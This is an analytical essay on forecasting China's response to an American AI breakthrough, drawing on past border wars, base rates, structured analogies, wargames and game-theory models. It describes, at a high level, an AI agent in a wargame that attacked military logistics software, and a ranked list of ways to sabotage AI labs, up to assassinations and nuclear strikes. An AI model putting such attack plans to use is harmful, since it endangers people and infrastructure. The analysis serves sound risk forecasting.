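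During the Cuban missile crisis, American aircraft photographed the Soviet missiles, and further flights could check that they had been removed. Within months, Kennedy's government was discussing an attack on China's nuclear programme, which it understood much less well and which threatened the United States less directly. Neither Kennedy nor Johnson ordered one. Chinese officials who wanted to repeat Kennedy's success in Cuba would need to demand something that Washington could do and Beijing could check. A halt to AI training would not meet both conditions.

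## What should a forecaster use besides the border wars?

A border and an AI laboratory differ in what Beijing can see, how long it can wait, what it can hit and what it risks, but the Chinese Communist Party would decide how to respond in either case. The best argument for still using the border wars is that they show how Chinese leaders reason when they think they are losing something, whether or not it is land.

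### How Chinese leaders reasoned

The statements Fravel collected from Chinese memoirs and official histories support this view. In 1954 Mao argued that China was about six months late in raising the liberation of Taiwan, and that waiting longer would be a "serious political mistake". According to a general on the planning staff, Mao thought before the 1958 shelling that China's restraint had made the Americans and the Nationalists see it as "weak and easily bullied". In June 1962 Zhou Enlai said that the Americans, Chiang Kai-shek and the Soviets were all exploiting China's difficulties. Leaders who reasoned this way about an AI breakthrough might see it as part of a campaign that already included chip controls and arms sales to Taiwan.

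Some of the losses that alarmed Beijing were hard to see on a map. In December 1957 Washington sent a lower-ranking official to replace its ambassador in talks with China, and Beijing took this as a downgrade. Between 1989 and 1994 support for independence in Taiwan rose from 8 to 27 percent, and in 1995 the United States gave Taiwan's president a visa. China responded with military exercises and missile tests. If opinion polls and a visa can make Beijing feel that its position is slipping, a rival's progress in AI might do the same, even without satellite pictures to show it. But the polls and the visa concerned a territorial claim, which an AI breakthrough would not.

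The record also suggests what form a Chinese response might take. Mao said the 1958 shelling should "deal with Chiang directly and the Americans indirectly". Before attacking India in 1962, he quoted a saying that "conflict creates communication", and he expected the attack to bring ten years of stability on the border. A leader with the same habits might answer an American breakthrough by striking a smaller and closer target than a laboratory, such as a Taiwan-held island, to make Washington negotiate. American strength might not deter this, since China has been willing to fight strong opponents.

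China has also used force for reasons other than land. In 1965 it mobilised troops on the Indian border to help Pakistan in its war with India, and clashes followed. Fravel leaves this episode and the 1979 invasion of Vietnam out of his 16 cases because China had no territorial aim in either. Someone forecasting China's response to an AI breakthrough has reason to include both.

Treating these habits as fixed has two problems. First, the leaders who had them are dead, and Xi Jinping has not started a war since he took power in 2012. Second, those earlier leaders also settled many disputes peacefully. Between 1960 and 1963, around the time of its war with India, China signed boundary agreements with Burma, Nepal, North Korea, Mongolia, Pakistan and Afghanistan. So even if China's leaders still think as Mao did, a forecaster would need to know how often that thinking led China to use force.

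### How often China has used force

Green and Armstrong (2004), in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, retell a story about the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who was on a team planning a new school course in Israel. The members guessed that they would need 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked the most experienced member how similar teams had done. The man recalled that about 40 percent had given up and that none of the others had finished in less than seven years. The project took eight years. The experienced member had known the base rate, the share of similar cases that turned out a certain way, but had not used it until Kahneman asked.

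By Fravel's count, China used force in 6 of 23 territorial disputes, a base rate of 26 percent. Treating the disputes as independent gives a 95 percent interval of about 13 to 46 percent, but they were not independent. The same leaders handled many of them at once, and six of the 23 were with the Soviet Union or its successor states. Counting those six as one dispute raises the rate to 33 percent.

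The rate changes much more if one counts something other than disputes.

| What is counted | Cases with force | All cases | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disputes, 1949–2005 | 6 | 23 | 26 percent |
| Disputes, with the six Soviet and post-Soviet ones as one | 6 | 18 | 33 percent |
| Years in which China began a use of force | 16 | 57 | 28 percent |
| Years of each dispute, added together | 16 | About 700 to 1,300 | 1 to 2 percent |
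| Times when China was losing ground (rough count) | 9 | 15 | 60 percent |
| The same, without three crises that American assurances helped to calm | 9 | 12 | 75 percent |

The first row gives the chance that a dispute turned violent at any time in up to 57 years, and the fourth gives the chance that a particular dispute turned violent in a particular year. The fourth row's range is wide because the disputes lasted for different lengths of time. They would total about 1,300 dispute-years if all 23 had stayed open throughout, and about 700 if they had lasted 30 years on average. A forecaster estimating what China would do in the year after a breakthrough could therefore start from 2 percent or 28 percent, depending on whether the question is about one dispute or all of them.

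The last two rows come closest to the claim that China fights when its position is worsening, but they are the least reliable, because they include only the declines that Fravel happens to describe. The nine with force are the Taiwan crises of 1954, 1958 and 1995–96, the fighting with India in 1962 and 1967, the occupation of the Indian post in 1986, the ambush of 1969, and the seizures in the Paracels in 1974 and the Spratlys in 1988. The six without force are:

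- South Vietnam's eviction of Chinese fishermen from the Paracels in 1959
- Chiang's mobilisation in 1962
- the Philippine and South Vietnamese occupation of islands in the Spratlys between 1970 and 1973
- Vietnam's occupation of five more features there between 1989 and 1991
- the statements by Taiwan's presidents in 1999 and 2002

Other readers would count the cases differently. For example, China's alarm at the occupations of the early 1970s helped cause its attack in the Paracels, so one could treat the two as a single case in which China used force. Historians also write more about declines that led to fighting than about those that did not, so the true rate of fighting is probably below 60 percent.

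Five of the 16 uses of force began in the 1950s, five in the 1980s and none between 1996 and 2005, when Fravel's list ends. None of the 16 was an attack on the undisputed territory of a nuclear-armed state. That is reassuring, but by the usual rule of thumb, something that has not happened in 57 years could still have a yearly chance as high as about 5 percent (3/57).

The base rate of 26 percent is a starting point, and the forecast depends mostly on how the forecaster thinks an AI contest compares with the old disputes. A 26 percent chance of violence is odds of 6 to 17. Suppose the forecaster thinks that the features of an AI contest, such as an opponent with nuclear weapons and no land to seize, are three times as typical of disputes that stayed peaceful as of those that turned violent. The odds then fall to 6 to 51, or about 11 percent. If the forecaster thinks these features are twice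 as typical of disputes that turned violent, the odds rise to 12 to 17, or about 41 percent.

### China's response to the chip controls

China has already suffered one loss in AI. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and much of the equipment for making them, and it has tightened the rules several times since.

Beijing first complained to the World Trade Organization. In 2023 it barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying chips from the American company Micron and began to require licences for exports of gallium and germanium, two metals that chipmakers use. In December 2024, a day after Washington tightened its chip controls, China banned exports of both metals to the United States. In 2025, partly in response to American tariffs, it began to require licences for exports of rare earths, which are used in magnets for cars and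 missiles. It suspended its broadest controls after Xi and Trump met that October. An analysis from May 2026, summarised in ThinkTankWeekly's *AI*, an index of think-tank reports, described China's hold on minerals as a way to dictate terms and buy time to strengthen its own technology.

China has used that time to build up its own chip industry. In 2023 Huawei released a phone with an advanced processor made in China, which surprised many American officials. In 2024 the government set up a chip investment fund of 344 billion yuan, or about $47 billion.

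Chinese companies also learned from American models by distillation. In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six of them, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of industrial-scale distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks in July, Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). One American official told Reuters that Washington considered distillation the main reason the gap had narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

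Spying has continued too. *Red Kraken*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, cites a 2025 Microsoft report that the Chinese state-backed hacking group Silk Typhoon had tried to get into companies that supply other firms' computer systems.

At the same time, Beijing kept talking to Washington about AI. Chinese and American officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss its risks, and that November Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. CNAS (2026) judged that the prospects for AI diplomacy had improved after Xi and Trump discussed the subject in Beijing in May 2026.

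In four years of chip controls, China has not publicly threatened or used military force over them. It did hold large exercises around Taiwan, but it mostly presented them as responses to what Taiwan's leaders had said or done. This record is better evidence about AI than any of the border wars, because it involves the present leadership, the present rival and the technology in question. It also fits the idea that China prefers measures short of force when it has them.

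This is still only one case. Adding it to the rough count above as a decline without force lowers the rate only from 60 to 56 percent. China could also hope to repair the damage from the controls. They slowed its companies but did not stop them, smugglers brought in some of the banned chips, and Chinese models stayed within months of the publicly available American ones. No American president claimed that the controls would let Washington dictate to Beijing. Nothing since 2022 has tested whether China would still rely on trade rules and patience if a breakthrough seemed to give the United States a decisive advantage and China no longer expected to catch up.

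### Using several analogies

Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong, who study forecasting, proposed a way to keep people from seizing on the first analogy that supports what they already think. An organiser describes the situation and lists its possible outcomes. Experts then name as many similar cases as they can, note the similarities and differences, rate each case's similarity from 0 to 10, and say which listed outcome it best matches. The organiser takes the outcome matched to each expert's highest-rated case as that expert's forecast. The organiser does not use the experts' own final guesses, because Green and Armstrong expected people to be good at supplying information but poor at combining it.

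They tested the method on eight real conflicts, including a hostile takeover, a nurses' pay dispute and a sit-in by artists, and disguised most of them. They recruited experts mainly through professional mailing lists, and the experts chose among three to six possible outcomes for each conflict.

| Source of the forecast | Number of forecasts | Correct, averaged over the conflicts |
|---|---|---|
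| Random guessing | – | 28 percent |
| Experts' unaided judgement | 106 | 32 percent |
| Structured analogies, all | 97 | 46 percent |
| Experts who named one analogy | 53 | 38 percent |
| Experts who named two or more | 44 | 56 percent |
| Two or more, with direct experience of the closest | 23 | 60 percent |

Specialists who had worked on conflicts for five years or more did slightly worse than those with less experience, and working with colleagues did not improve accuracy. In 22 cases, experts made a forecast that contradicted their own analogies. They were right 25 percent of the time, while the mechanical rule would have been right 45 percent of the time.

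Only one of the eight conflicts was between states. Two neighbours had moved troops to their common border, and the downstream country was threatening to bomb the upstream country's new dam. Structured analogies did best here, with 11 of 12 forecasts correct, compared with 4 of 8 for unaided experts. A threat to bomb a rival's dam is fairly close to a threat to bomb its data centres, but one success is weak evidence.

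The experiment has other weaknesses. Green and Armstrong did not assign experts to the two methods at random. They also counted people who could not think of any analogy as unaided forecasters, so the structured group contained only people who could, and they may have understood the conflicts better to begin with. Structured analogies did worse than unaided judgement on the nurses' dispute and were right only 8 percent of the time on the takeover.

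INFORMS's *Don’t Trust Experts’ Forecasts, O.R. Study Says* describes related research in which experts' high-confidence forecasts were right 28 percent of the time and their low-confidence forecasts 41 percent. An analyst who sounds sure of what Beijing would do may therefore be no more reliable than one who hesitates.

Experts applying the procedure to an AI breakthrough would list the 1962 war alongside America's decision not to bomb China's nuclear plants in 1964, Israel's attack on the Iraqi reactor at Osirak in 1981 and China's response to the chip controls. An expert who rated the American decision as the most similar would in effect forecast that China would not attack, and one who chose Osirak would forecast an air strike. The method cannot determine who is right, but it requires both experts to explain which precedent they are relying on and why. It would probably work less well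 here than in the experiments, since nobody has direct experience of anything like an AGI race.

### Games and models

Forecasters can also use simulated interaction, in which participants take the roles of the parties to a conflict and negotiate or fight until they reach an outcome, which serves as the forecast. INFORMS reports that an earlier study by Green found 47 percent fewer errors with this method.

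In RAND's exercises on the arrival of AGI, Predd and colleagues present participants with a crisis that is also a sign of progress towards a world transformed by AI, and a simulated national security adviser leads the discussion. For *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, another report in the series, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues had participants act as the Principals Committee, the president's most senior national security advisers. The purpose of the series is to find out what the US government should prepare for. The players make American choices and the organisers decide in advance what China has done, so the exercises are evidence about how Americans might react to a Chinese move, but not about how likely that move is.

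In *Red Kraken*, an AI agent makes China's choices. It began by disrupting the contractors that move supplies for the American military. When the American side kept defending a broad range of systems, the agent attacked undefended logistics software and then the data that planners used to forecast demand and schedule cargo. This is a useful way to find weak points that a human planner might miss. The problem with using it as a forecast is that an AI agent has no party to keep in power and no cities to lose. Language models also learn about China largely from what people have written, including the claim that Beijing shoots first.

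A forecaster can use a mathematical model, which doesn't need people to play it. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a RAND paper, starts with the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two sides does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, although both would gain if they cooperated. The numbers below, which are illustrative and not Root's, show what one state gets from each combination of choices.

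| | The rival cooperates | The rival sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Sabotage | 4 | 1 |

Sabotage gives a state a payoff of 4 instead of 3 if its rival cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if its rival sabotages. Each state therefore chooses sabotage, and both end up with 1 when they could have had 3. Root finds that the competition gets worse when he adds "wonder weapons" that AGI might make possible, repeated rounds of play or the option of a preemptive strike.

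Root adds dangers that both states share, such as an AI that nobody controls or one that terrorists can use, and finds that they could make cooperation possible. In the illustration, suppose that each state that chooses sabotage adds to such a danger, which takes 1.5 from both states. Sabotaging a cooperative rival now yields 2.5, less than the 3 from cooperating. Against a rival that sabotages, cooperating yields –1.5 and sabotage –2. Each state now does better by cooperating in either case, as it would with any shared loss above 1.

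The model shows what would have to change for the two governments to hold back, but its answer depends on the payoffs, and nobody knows what Xi Jinping's are. The simplest version also predicts that the two countries should already be sabotaging each other, though neither is publicly known to have done so on any serious scale. In another RAND model, states decide whether to speed up their own work by weighing the perceived benefits of getting to AGI first against perceived risks such as loss of control, so it bears only indirectly on whether one would attack the other.

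### Estimating each step

Delaney divides the forecast into three steps and estimates the probability of each. The chance that China would expect a near-total loss of power and then attack or sabotage American AI is 42 percent (0.7 × 0.6). Delaney puts the chance that the United States would then back down rather than risk a world war at roughly 60 percent, which makes the chance of all three about 25 percent (0.42 × 0.6).

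The third step depends on American politics. Delaney expects voters to care more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating China, and thinks Beijing might offer to limit its own AI work in return. But some Americans would see backing down as weakness, and American companies might carry on in underground data centres. The most dangerous outcome would be for China to attack and the United States not to back down. Delaney gives no probability for that, but his numbers imply about 17 percent (0.42 × 0.4).

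None of these figures is the chance of a war like those of 1950 to 1979. Delaney's second step also counts covert action, and he lists the possibilities in order of severity:

1. cyberattacks on training runs and data centres
2. sabotage that nobody can trace to China, such as paying American criminals to cut cables
3. frequent assassinations of leading researchers
4. missile strikes with conventional warheads
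5. smaller nuclear strikes on AI infrastructure
6. nuclear explosions high above the United States, to destroy electronics across much of the country

He thinks the likelihood falls sharply from the top of the list to the bottom. If one in ten of the Chinese campaigns he imagines included missile strikes or worse, the chance of an open attack would be about 4 percent, though the one in ten is arbitrary. He also thinks attacks on American soil would seem less outlandish if the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan, so a forecaster might want separate estimates for peacetime and wartime.

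The main strength of Delaney's method is that a reader can change one number and see how the final estimate changes. Someone who gives China only a 30 percent chance of acting gets a final estimate of 13 percent. Small disagreements about every step can also make a large difference, since lowering all three estimates by ten points gives 15 percent and raising them all by ten gives 39. The errors may not cancel out, because a forecaster who is too gloomy about one step will probably be too gloomy about the others.

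Delaney also mislabels his final 25 percent. He describes it as the chance that these dynamics slow AI by at least six months, but his second step already requires a delay of that length. By his own definition, the chance of the delay is 42 percent, and 25 percent is the chance that Washington also gives way. The chain also leaves out a possibility Delaney notes, that the United States might hold back in advance because it expected China to act.

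The numbers are one researcher's judgement, and there are no past cases to check them against. Burdette and Demelash avoid this problem by listing the variables that affect the risk without multiplying any numbers, but a planner cannot tell from such a list whether to prepare for a 5 percent chance or a 50 percent one.

Forecasters could make such estimates easier to check by adding questions that will have answers soon. For example, they could estimate the chance that Beijing will restrict another mineral within three months of the next American chip rule, or that *People's Daily* will describe a foreign AI project as a threat to China's security before the end of 2027. If forecasters repeatedly got such questions wrong, readers would have little reason to trust their estimates about missiles.
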